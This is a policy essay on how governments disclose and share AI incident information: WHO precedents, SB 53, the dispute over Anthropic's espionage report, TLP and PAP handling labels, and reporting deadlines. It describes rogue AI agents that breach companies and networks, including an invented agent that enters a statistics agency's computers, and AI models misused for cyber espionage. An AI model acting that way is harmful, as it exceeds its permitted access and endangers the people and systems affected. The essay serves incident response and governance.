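The fourth paragraph allows but does not require WHO to publish information covered by the second paragraph. WHO may do so only after it has made that information available to governments, and only if other information about the same event is already public and there is a need for an authoritative and independent account.

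WHO often confirms news that is already out. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) traces the first public reports of Covid-19. ProMED-mail, an outbreak-alert service, reported the illness on 30 December 2019, and WHO's office in China became aware of it the next day. WHO published its first Disease Outbreak News report on the illness on 5 January. Some notifications never reach the public because the reporting country wants them kept confidential.

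The requirement that an event already be public before governments publish information about it protects countries that report early. But it works badly for AI incidents where people could protect themselves if they knew. If an AI agent has copied someone's bank details, that person needs to know even if no journalist has noticed. An arrangement for AI incidents should therefore allow publication when the news is already out or when people outside government could reduce the harm by acting.

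### California's confidential reports

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, keeps much more from the public. Under the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

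The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments, so a warning to one of them based on these reports would probably have to go through the federal government.

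From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027.

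CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers of an anonymised summary will not learn which models pose a threat. Anonymity may also be difficult to achieve, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and a recognisable detail could identify one of them. To avoid this, the Office may have to make its descriptions so vague that researchers can do little more than count incidents.

Those counts could still help lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But a yearly total comes too late to warn anyone, and it may omit the best-known incident of 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the Hugging Face breach met the reporting threshold.

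California may soon collect more information about AI incidents. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement does not list wider publication of incident reports among them.

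WHO's public reports are a better precedent for a government's public summary than California's anonymous yearly report, because they name the country and the disease and can appear while readers still have time to act. A report like California's would still be a useful addition, especially for near misses that call for no action by the public.

### Does publication stop people from reporting?

GovAI found that the public learned of the recent AI incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several places already had reporting laws, but the news did not come out through them, and GovAI concludes that those laws have important gaps.

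GovAI's finding shows that official silence often fails to keep an incident out of the news. This supports fuller publication, with two reservations. California's reports are confidential by law, so the public could not have learned of an incident from them even if companies had reported everything. GovAI could also examine only incidents that became known, so its finding doesn't show how many others official secrecy has kept hidden.

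Relying on companies to publish would leave some countries much better informed than others. The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks involving their products.

Over time, publication also lets outsiders find gaps in reporting that they couldn't find in a confidential database. Weets and colleagues could study how WHO reports outbreaks because 242 of its reports from 2020 to 2023 were on a public website. They found, for instance, that none covered the Omicron variant of Covid-19, although earlier reports had covered Alpha and Beta.

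The argument for confidentiality is that people who fear the consequences of a report will write a vague one or none at all. According to WHO (2016), Articles 6 to 11 of the International Health Regulations are meant to encourage countries to share information before anyone declares an emergency. Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding someone responsible, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A voluntary system for learning will not work if the regulator that receives the reports can also fine the people who send them.

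Countries can also suffer for openness. Weets and colleagues describe the travel restrictions that followed the discovery of Omicron as an unprecedented breakdown of international norms. They suggest that WHO's silence on the variant could reflect such pressures or could be chance. But keeping a report from the public would not have protected the reporting country from travel restrictions, because the governments that impose them can read the confidential postings.

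None of these sources measures how much publishing summaries reduces reporting. There is stronger evidence that penalties deter reporting than that publication does. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which legally protect companies that report early and candidly. These would address the fear of penalties and still let a government tell the public what happened.

Governments could do something similar by agreeing before any incident which facts will become public. State A would then know that the date, the harm and the advice will appear in a summary, while its frank account of what the developer did wrong will stay in the restricted versions. Some governments will still report less than they would if everything stayed secret. That is acceptable when people can use the summary to protect themselves, but for a near miss that harmed nobody, secrecy may be more valuable than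 a prompt public notice.

### The complaint about Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its Claude model to attack other organisations. Many security specialists were unimpressed by how little the public version contained.

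They complained mainly about indicators of compromise, the signs of an attack that defenders search for. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report had none. He added that the techniques it described were standard and detectable with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail, including prompts, code samples and the points where the model had failed.

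The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who complained that readers could verify very little and could not tell who was at risk. The article contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published the month before. Volexity's report also described attackers who appeared to use AI, but it included indicators.

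Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. Anthropic had, in effect, made a restricted disclosure and a public one.

This is a reasonable answer to Easterly, since working prompts and code would help imitators, but a weaker one to Beaumont. A list of the attackers' network addresses would be of little use to an imitator, and Anthropic had already disrupted the operation by November. A small organisation with no agreement could not use the private list to check its own records. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the addresses for a time, such as a continuing investigation, but two months had passed since the detection. SC Media noted that Anthropic may have needed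 some of that time for legitimate purposes.

Anthropic has since published more. The account of a Russian espionage operation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has a section for indicators of compromise, and names the malicious programs the attackers used and the kinds of organisation they targeted.

A government can avoid the same complaint by deciding separately whether to publish each indicator. It should publish those that defenders can use and that reveal little about a victim, once doing so would no longer interfere with an investigation. If it has to restrict the rest, the summary should tell people who run computer networks how to request them.

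### A public summary for the invented incident

State A publishes the summary below at noon on 6 March, ten hours after investigators connected the activity to State C. Both affected countries have read it in advance, and State B has agreed that the summary may mention the statistics agency. The summary names the developer, here called Company D, but leaves out the 40 accounts and the suspected method of entry. Its advice about survey answers is a precaution.

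> **Incident A-1: public summary, 6 March, 12:00 UTC**
>
> On 3 March, an AI agent run by Company D in State A entered computers at State B's statistics agency without permission. The activity also affected State C. The company stopped the agent that day, and investigators have found no activity since. The agent opened files at the agency. Investigators do not yet know whether it copied or changed any, or why it entered. If you have answered State B's surveys, you should be wary of messages that mention your answers. The agency will contact you if it finds that the agent copied your information. If you manage a computer network, you can ask your country's contact point for the signs to search for. The three governments have more detailed reports. The next update will be on 9 March.

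## Marking each version so that recipients know what they may do with it

Anyone may copy or forward State A's public summary. The government report and the annex need limits on sharing that recipients can know without calling State A. Suppose a duty officer in State B wants to send the list of 40 accounts to the company that manages the statistics agency's sign-in system. If the report has no handling marking, the officer must wait for permission or guess.

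### The labels of the Traffic Light Protocol

Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, dated August 2022, has four labels. One of them, AMBER, also has a stricter form.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When the source should use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it from the source; at a meeting, only the people present | Acting on it carries a significant risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
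| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but clients should not have it |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Recipients need help to act on it, but wider sharing would be risky |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | The wider community should be aware of it |
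| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

Clients are the people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A community is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust. If the source does not define the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cybersecurity.

In a document, the label goes in the header and footer of every page. In an email, it goes directly before the information it covers, and preferably in the subject line too. If a label covers only part of a text, the sender should also mark where that part ends. Translators must leave the labels as they are, so a Chinese translation of a report still has "TLP:AMBER" at the top.

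Speech is riskier because, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), listeners should assume TLP:CLEAR when a speaker gives no label. If an engineer briefs the annex's readers on how the agent got in and forgets to give a label, those readers may repeat the details to anyone. The arrangement should make TLP:RED the default for these briefings.

Only the source can allow wider sharing than the label permits, and it can also add restrictions. A recipient who passes AMBER information to a client should re-mark it AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise, as CISA points out, each client could pass it to its own clients, and AMBER would soon mean the same as GREEN. People who received the same information from the source, such as the annex's readers, may discuss it with each other whatever the label.

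The rule about permission can trap a government that depends on a company for its facts. If Company D marks its first message to State A as TLP:RED, the official who reads it may not forward any of it to State B. State A needs the company's permission before there is an incident, in a sentence such as this:

> State A may give other governments any symptoms, known harm and protective steps that a developer reports, whatever label the developer has used.

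### What TLP does not control

TLP is not a secrecy classification, has no rules on encryption, and has no legal force. In the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the Biden administration promised to follow the labels on cybersecurity information that people and companies share voluntarily, but only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy".

Response teams respect the labels mainly because a team that leaks will stop receiving reports. That is a strong incentive for teams that exchange information every week, but two rival governments that exchange one alert a year have less to lose. A sender should therefore not rely on a label to protect information that would do serious harm if it leaked, and should share it only in the reading room or not at all.

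The labels also restrict only who may see information, not what recipients may do with it. APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, criticizes TLP for covering only whom the recipient may share with. A recipient can obey the label and still cause trouble. For example, if an outsider is directing the agent and State B blocks the network addresses in State A's report, the outsider learns that someone has noticed.

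### The Permissible Actions Protocol

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), puts a second label, the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), on the operational information it shares. PAP uses the same colours as TLP to show what a recipient may do with the information. It first appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform for exchanging information about malicious software. The table is based on the answers in ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*.

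| Label | Search copied records on an isolated system | Search live systems | Block traffic | Upload to an online analysis service that may share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP:RED | Yes | No | No | No |
| PAP:AMBER | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PAP:GREEN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PAP:CLEAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PAP:GREEN still rules out intrusive actions, such as breaking into the attacker's computer. PAP:CLEAR leaves only the limits set by law and licences.

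ANSSI uses eight of the sixteen combinations of the two labels. TLP:CLEAR always goes with PAP:CLEAR, which makes sense because nobody can control what the public does with a published list. TLP:AMBER with PAP:GREEN lets a few identified organisations block an attack. TLP:RED with PAP:RED is for cases where the attacker must not suspect anything.

Even when an AI incident has no human attacker, an active agent may react to being blocked, for instance by trying a different account. If several countries have found the same agent, PAP:AMBER would let them all search first and then block it together at an agreed hour. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent is causing little harm in the meantime.

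No PAP level forbids recipients from using the information to build a better model. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses comes closer, but it still lets members create training data from shared information to fix known safety gaps. A government sharing an annex with a rival should leave out this permission, because the government can't check what else a developer taught the model with the same data.

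The restriction on uploading is easy to break by accident. An official may paste a report into a chatbot to translate it, and the company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy. A sentence under the label would help: "Do not enter this document into an online service that keeps or shares what users submit."

### The Information Exchange Policy

*Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) describes FIRST's more detailed scheme, a set of fields that software can read and attach to shared information. The table applies the main fields to the short alert that State A can send to contact points other than State B's.

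| Field | Options | State A's choice for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption when forwarding | Must, may | May |
| Permitted actions | None; ask the sender first; actions visible only inside the recipient's network; indirect actions visible outside it; any action | None of these fits |
| Telling affected parties | May, must not | May |
| TLP label | The four colours | GREEN |
| Naming the sender when forwarding | Must, may, must not | May |
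| Reselling the information unchanged | May, must not | Must not |
| Start and end dates | Any date, or none | From 3 March, with no end date |

State A wants State C to be able to block the addresses but not attack them, since some may belong to Company D. The field for permitted actions does not fit this case. An attacker can see when someone blocks its traffic, so blocking requires the field's widest option, which allows any action. PAP:GREEN is a better choice here.

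The field for affected parties, on the other hand, fills a gap in TLP. If State B finds signs in its own copy of an AMBER report that the agent also reached State C, under TLP alone it would have to ask State A before forwarding anything. With this field set to "may", State B can immediately give State C the part that concerns it. However, the framework is inconsistent about RED information. The heading of the relevant entry allows sharing only between the original recipient and the affected party, but the explanation below it also lets the recipient tell colleagues.

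The scheme has other awkward features for urgent messages between governments. A sender can't edit a policy after defining it and must create a new one. If two policies for the same information overlap in time, the recipient must apply a strict default that includes TLP:RED and a ban on telling affected parties, so a mistake in a date could stop a warning from being passed on. The 2019 version still uses WHITE, the old name for CLEAR. Like TLP, the scheme is not a legal agreement.

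TLP and PAP labels with a few plain sentences are enough for a report that people will read at night. The Information Exchange Policy is more useful as a checklist when writing those sentences, and in the data files that software will process.

### American practice for AI incidents

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) applies TLP to information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities that companies and other partners voluntarily share with the agency. The sender's label determines how widely recipients may share it.

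AMBER information may reach more recipients than its sender expects. Under CISA's guide to the labels, a government agency that receives it may pass it to constituents, regional governments and "national security partner agencies" that need to know it. If the label is AMBER+STRICT, the agency needs permission to send the document to any of them, although it may use what it has learned to protect them. An AI company that wants CISA to warn a power utility, but does not want an intelligence agency to read about its unreleased model, would have to add a sentence saying so.

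The playbook's legal protections depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which a stopgap measure keeps in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. If the protections lapse, a TLP label will not replace them, and company lawyers may well advise sharing less.

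The playbook is also mainly about cybersecurity, so it suits attacks on AI systems better than cases where an agent acts without instructions. The October 2026 guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, which is marked TLP:CLEAR, covers those cases. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Each requires a different version of the facts, with a different label.

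It is less certain which American office will handle such reports. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that a planned centre for exchanging information on AI security had no completion date. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a newer clearinghouse linking government and companies, which has begun to receive information about vulnerabilities and prioritise repairs. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA is not part of that task force.

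CISA, which co-chairs the FIRST group that governs the TLP labels, knows them unusually well, but the US Treasury, which has led the talks with China, may have few people who use them every day. Before relying on a label, a foreign sender should ask who will open the message and whether that person knows what AMBER means.

### Drafting for conflicts with national rules

Response teams can usually sort out a misunderstanding about a label by telephone. This is harder for governments, because they are large and their officials must obey laws that TLP was never meant to affect. An informal arrangement can't override those laws, but it can help each side know what to expect.

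FIRST defines an organisation as a group with formal membership and common policies, which could mean State B's contact point, its foreign ministry or its whole government. For teams with national responsibility, "clients" includes "stakeholders and constituents", which could be almost anyone in the country.

National agencies interpret these definitions differently. ANSSI lets its own TLP:RED information circulate within a legal entity among people who need it, while FIRST restricts RED to individual recipients. ANSSI also lets an organisation give AMBER information to a contractor that protects its systems, whereas CISA tells organisations to get the source's permission first. ANSSI applies FIRST's definitions to information from others that has only a TLP label, so its looser reading of RED should not expose another country's RED information. But the disagreement over contractors could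 delay a repair. If the statistics agency has outsourced its security, it may be unsure whether it can show the 40 accounts to the contractor, even though only the contractor can lock them.

> FIRST's definitions apply, with these changes. "Organisation" means the offices each government has named in Schedule 1. "Clients" means the owners of affected systems and the contractors that protect those systems. Contractors may use the information only for the affected client. An intelligence or military agency is not a client unless the originator agrees.

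State A could not verify that State B complies with the last sentence. It should assume that State B's intelligence agencies will want to read any report about a foreign agent in a government network.

The law may require a recipient to pass information on, whatever its label. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires federal agencies to share cyber threat indicators with one another. A foreign government that sends one agency a list of network addresses marked AMBER+STRICT should not count on that agency keeping the list to itself.

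> Each government lists in Schedule 2 the laws that may require it to pass on a notification. If one of them applies, the recipient tells the originator who will receive the information, in advance where the law allows. The recipient passes on only what the law requires and keeps the originator's label on it.

With this list, a sender can put the addresses in a separate attachment, so that a law about indicators does not also apply to the rest of the report.

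A journalist in State B may request the report under freedom of information law, and FIRST does not intend its labels to affect such requests. A sentence saying that the report is supplied in confidence may have more effect, so it is worth adding to the label. Section 27 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, for instance, exempts confidential information from another state and takes account of the terms on which that state supplied it. Officials must still weigh the public interest before they withhold the information.

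> State A supplies this document in confidence and requires State B to hold it in confidence. If anyone requests it under an access-to-information law, State B tells State A within two working days and considers any objections before deciding whether to release it. State B may release the public summary at any time.

The author should still write as if a court might release the report in a few years. By then the account names will probably be harmless, but a careless guess about who was to blame may still do harm.

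**Secrecy classifications.** TLP and PAP do not replace national markings such as Restricted or Secret, as ANSSI makes clear. If State A has classified a fact as Secret, marking it TLP:AMBER does not make it lawful to send. A more common problem may be that a cautious official in State B marks the whole report Secret when it arrives. If the agency's database staff have no security clearance, they then can't read the list of accounts they are supposed to lock.

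> State A sends State B only what its own law allows it to release. State B may classify its copy, but it keeps the symptoms and protective steps in a separate unclassified document that carries State A's labels, for the people who must act on them.

State B can agree to this only if its classification rules allow it, so its lawyers should check before an incident.

### Marking the invented incident

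State A's first report to State B needs three different TLP labels, because a single label would be either too strict for the network addresses or too loose for the entry on State A's own role. It is better to put the material under each label on separate pages than to mark where each label begins and ends within the text, which someone in State B would then have to cut up before forwarding.

| Pages | Entries | Label | Reason |
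|---|---|---|---|
| Cover page | State A's own role; other countries; duty officer's telephone number | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Diplomats and the contact point need these entries. The people searching computers do not. |
| Main report and attachment 1 | What happened and when; harm; remaining access; suspected cause; the 40 accounts; steps for the agency | TLP:AMBER, PAP:GREEN | The agency and its contractors have to act on these facts, which name a victim whose systems may still be open. |
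| Attachment 2 | Network addresses; the pattern of many sign-ins from one address; advice to search for both | TLP:GREEN, PAP:GREEN | Any network in State B could be affected, and these signs reveal nothing about the agency. |

Marking the list of 40 accounts AMBER+STRICT would restrict it to the offices in Schedule 1. If the statistics agency is not one of those offices, the list would never reach the people who can lock the accounts. The cover page can carry the stricter marking because the foreign ministry is on the schedule.

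PAP:GREEN lets State B lock the accounts and block the addresses. State B would gain little by waiting, even though blocking would alert any outsider who was directing the agent. Investigators don't yet know whether there was one, but an outsider would already know something was wrong because Company D stopped the training run at 13:30.

The alert to other contact points has the same labels as attachment 2, plus a sentence defining the community: "You may share this with any organisation that runs or protects a computer network in your country." Without that sentence, recipients would assume that GREEN covers only people who work in cybersecurity, and a small hospital might not get the addresses. The definition also lets contact points keep the public summary's promise that people who manage networks can ask which signs to search for.

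The annex needs the tightest limits, but a single RED label would cause a problem. The readers are supposed to tell their officials whether the evidence supports State A's account, and TLP:RED forbids them to share what they have read with anyone else. State A therefore adds a permission to the first page:

> Each reader may advise their own government in writing on whether the evidence supports State A's account and which systems to change. The advice is TLP:AMBER+STRICT. It must not quote or describe the contents of parts 4 to 7 or part 9.

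The labels for the twelve parts are as follows.

| Parts of the annex | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms; 11. Withheld items | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Officials should know what their experts could not see. The readers' names could attract spies. |
| 2. Competing explanations; 3. Timeline; 8. Link to State C | TLP:RED, PAP:AMBER | Readers need to compare these parts with live records, but have no reason to block anything themselves. |
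| 4. The agent; 5. Record of actions; 7. Way in; 9. Attempts to reproduce it | TLP:RED, PAP:RED | These parts could reveal what the model can do or help someone repeat the intrusion. |
| 6. Records from State B | TLP:RED, PAP:RED, unless State B chooses otherwise | State B is the originator, so State A can't relax the label. |
| 10. Fixes; 12. Open questions | TLP:AMBER, PAP:GREEN | System owners have to apply the fixes and look for the missing records. |

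The timeline combines Company D's records with State B's, so each entry needs its own label. State B has not yet agreed to show its records to State C's readers, so State A prepares a full copy for State B's readers and a copy without the second entry below for State C's.

> **TLP:RED, PAP:AMBER. Readers from States B and C.** 3 March, 01:00 UTC. The agent signs in to an agency account for the first time. Source: Company D. **End of TLP:RED.**
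>
> **TLP:RED, PAP:AMBER. Readers from State B only.** 3 March, 01:20 UTC. The agent opens its first file. Source: State B, which must approve any further sharing. **End of TLP:RED.**

The public summary is TLP:CLEAR and PAP:CLEAR throughout. It is already on a website, but officials will also receive it by email alongside the restricted versions, and the label shows them which one they can read out to a journalist. Some facts will appear under two labels. The agency's name, for instance, is AMBER in the report of 3 March and CLEAR in the summary of 6 March. The arrangement should allow anyone to repeat a fact once the originator has published it, even though the older report keeps its label until State A lifts it.

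## Setting the clock: when more detail is due

State A has promised State B one more report, by 14:00 on 4 March, and the labels on its documents stay in place until State A lifts them. Without a schedule for further detail, State A could stop after that report. Once the emergency is over, the engineers have other work, and some official has a reason to hesitate over each further detail. State B would still have a page of entries marked "unknown" and no date by which to expect answers.

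A schedule also makes it easier to send very little at first. Early facts are few and often wrong, and a sender who knows that a second report is due can leave a gap instead of guessing. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity at organisations such as hospitals and power companies, works this way. The text reproduced on Springlex gives an organisation 24 hours to send an early warning. Where applicable, the warning indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. By 72 hours, it must add a first assessment of severity and impact, with any indicators of compromise it has. The final report is due a month later.

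Restrictions need dates too, because some details, such as a description of a software flaw, become safer to share after a repair.

### Deadlines in existing rules

Most existing deadlines apply to companies. Besides NIS2, the EU has the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the act's deadlines. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act is the counterpart to California's SB 53. By contrast, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets rules for how governments investigate and report accidents.

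| Rule | What starts the clock | First message | Later messages | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | The manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are using the flaw | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
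| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | The manufacturer becomes aware of the incident | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report within a month of that | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | A complete report if the first was incomplete; no number of days | No duty to report until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
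| General-purpose AI code | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | Every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | In use, but voluntary |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed date | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | No fixed date | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
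| Annex 13 | The accident | As quickly as possible | Preliminary report within 30 days; final report within 12 months if possible | In force |

The code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The later deadlines in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

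Article 73 is the row in the table most likely to mislead someone who copies it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law that delays several of the AI Act's duties took effect on 27 July 2026. The amended text, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 73 itself. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the law does postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the two later dates in the table, the first for stand-alone systems and the second for AI in regulated products.

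The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The aviation schedule

Annex 13 is the only entry in the table under which governments report to each other. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, operated, designed and built. It must not delay the notice because some details are missing. For all but small aircraft, a preliminary report goes to those countries within 30 days, or immediately if it contains something that directly affects safety.

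The final report should be public within a year. If the investigators need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing their progress and any safety problems found. This is a good rule to copy, because an AI investigation may also never settle the cause, and a yearly statement prevents a government from quietly dropping the case.

Aviation's starting event works less well for AI. Everyone knows when an aircraft has crashed, but a developer may notice an agent's activity too late. The 48-hour proposal for the United States and China has the same weakness.

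### Starting a government's clock

Starting the clock at "awareness" avoids that problem, but the moment of awareness can be disputed. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes European Commission guidance from July 2026, under which a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. A slow assessment therefore delays the deadline. The RAISE Act's clock has a similar weakness because the developer decides when it has "determined" that an incident occurred.

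A government has a further difficulty because it is so large. A regulator or an intelligence agency may know of an incident for days before the contact point does. The arrangement can deal with this by using the list of offices that each government has already named in Schedule 1:

> The clock starts when any office in Schedule 1 learns, from any source, that an AI incident may have affected another country. The office does not need to know the cause or confirm any harm.

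The phrase "from any source" covers warnings from a victim or an outside researcher, but it doesn't address cases where a government has left its own intelligence agency off the list.

Company deadlines and government deadlines also add up. If a developer takes the full 15 days that SB 53 allows, and officials then take another 24 hours to warn a foreign government, the warning arrives on day 16. A government that promises to notify other governments within 24 hours should therefore shorten its companies' deadline for reporting incidents that may have crossed a border.

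The EU's amended AI Act has a related gap. Under Article 73, companies report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. But a company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead. The AI Office must promptly inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, but the paragraph that creates this route does not require it to inform the country where the incident occurred.

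Recipients need a deadline too. Under NIS2, the authority that receives an early warning must reply with initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible (Advisera, *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*). State B should give State A feedback on the same schedule, since State B's records may show activity that Company D can't see.

### Time, new facts and fixes

Another message can become due when a set amount of time has passed, the facts have changed, or someone has completed a fix.

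A deadline in hours or days is the easiest to apply, because a duty officer only has to check the time. The sender should write even when it has learned nothing new, so that State B knows from an update such as "No new findings since yesterday" that the searches are continuing and that it has not missed a message.

But a deadline takes no account of events. If the agent becomes active again at hour 30, State B should not have to wait until hour 72 to hear about it. The nuclear accident convention deals with this by requiring further reports as relevant information becomes available. An AI arrangement should list the changes that call for an immediate message, so that nobody has to debate whether a change is important enough:

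- investigators find a victim in another country;
- the agent is active again, or a step to contain it has failed;
- an entry marked "known" turns out to be wrong;
- a protective step in an earlier report turns out to be harmful or useless.

A tired official can check all of these. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado warn that triggers based on legal concepts, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, can be impractical to test under time pressure. They suggest defining measurable substitutes before an incident. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms already have some, including a disruption of more than 24 hours and effects in at least two member states.

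A completed fix is mainly a reason to release details that were too dangerous to release before. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. According to Springlex, the Act also has the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wait for a fix before adding the flaw to the public European vulnerability database, in agreement with the manufacturer.

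For some AI incidents, publishing details as soon as a fix is available is too early. After the PHP fixes in October 2026, mass attacks began within days, while many websites were still installing them. Before State A describes a flaw publicly, it should wait until the known victims have installed the fix and someone has checked that it works. It can't wait for every user, because some will never update.

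Other incidents have no fix. If thousands of people have downloaded a model that helps with cyberattacks, nobody can repair all the copies. A restriction that ends only with a fix would then be permanent, so each restriction also needs a date on which the originator must lift it or give a reason for keeping it.

| Restricted item | When to lift or loosen the restriction | Review no later than |
|---|---|---|
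| Network addresses | Secrecy no longer helps the investigation | Day 14 |
| Names of the 40 accounts | The agency has closed the accounts and saved the records | Day 28 |
| Type of flaw the agent used | Known victims have installed a fix and checked it | Day 28 |
| Name and abilities of the unreleased model | The developer releases the model, or others publish a similar one | Day 90 |
| Records from State B | State B agrees | Day 90 |
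| Working steps for the intrusion | No automatic release | Day 90 |

The review dates are suggestions. Reviewers will usually keep the restriction on the last item, but they should have to decide to do so.

### When a government may hold information back

The Cyber Resilience Act has detailed rules for delaying a warning. A manufacturer reports to the response team in the EU country where it has its main establishment. That team normally passes the report on without delay to teams in the other countries where the product is sold. It may wait in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which has been in force since May 2026.

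The team must judge that the security risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, and that labels such as TLP and PAP can't reduce those risks enough. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or protective guidance within 72 hours. If it fails to, the team must share the report.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack, particularly one that needs little skill. The team must share the report once a fix or guidance is available.
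- The team can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the other teams to protect their countries. It must send the rest once a fix or guidance is available.
- The team is acting as a trusted go-between for people who are disclosing a flaw in a coordinated way. It must share the report when the delay is no longer strictly necessary and those people agree.

Separate rules let the team withhold a report from a single counterpart that has suffered a security incident or seems unable to keep secrets. The team can delay the report until the counterpart has recovered or shown that it has corrected the problem.

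The condition about partial sharing is close to tiered disclosure, because recipients get what they need to defend themselves and the sensitive remainder follows later. The order of the tests is also sensible, because an official has to consider whether a stricter label would be enough before deciding to say nothing.

However, only the first condition has a limit in hours. Under the others, the delay may last as long as "strictly necessary", which in practice may mean until the manufacturer produces a fix. The main check on abuse is that a team that delays must immediately tell ENISA why and when it intends to share. ENISA usually has the report already. Two governments with a private channel have no such third party, so the recipient itself has to know that something is missing:

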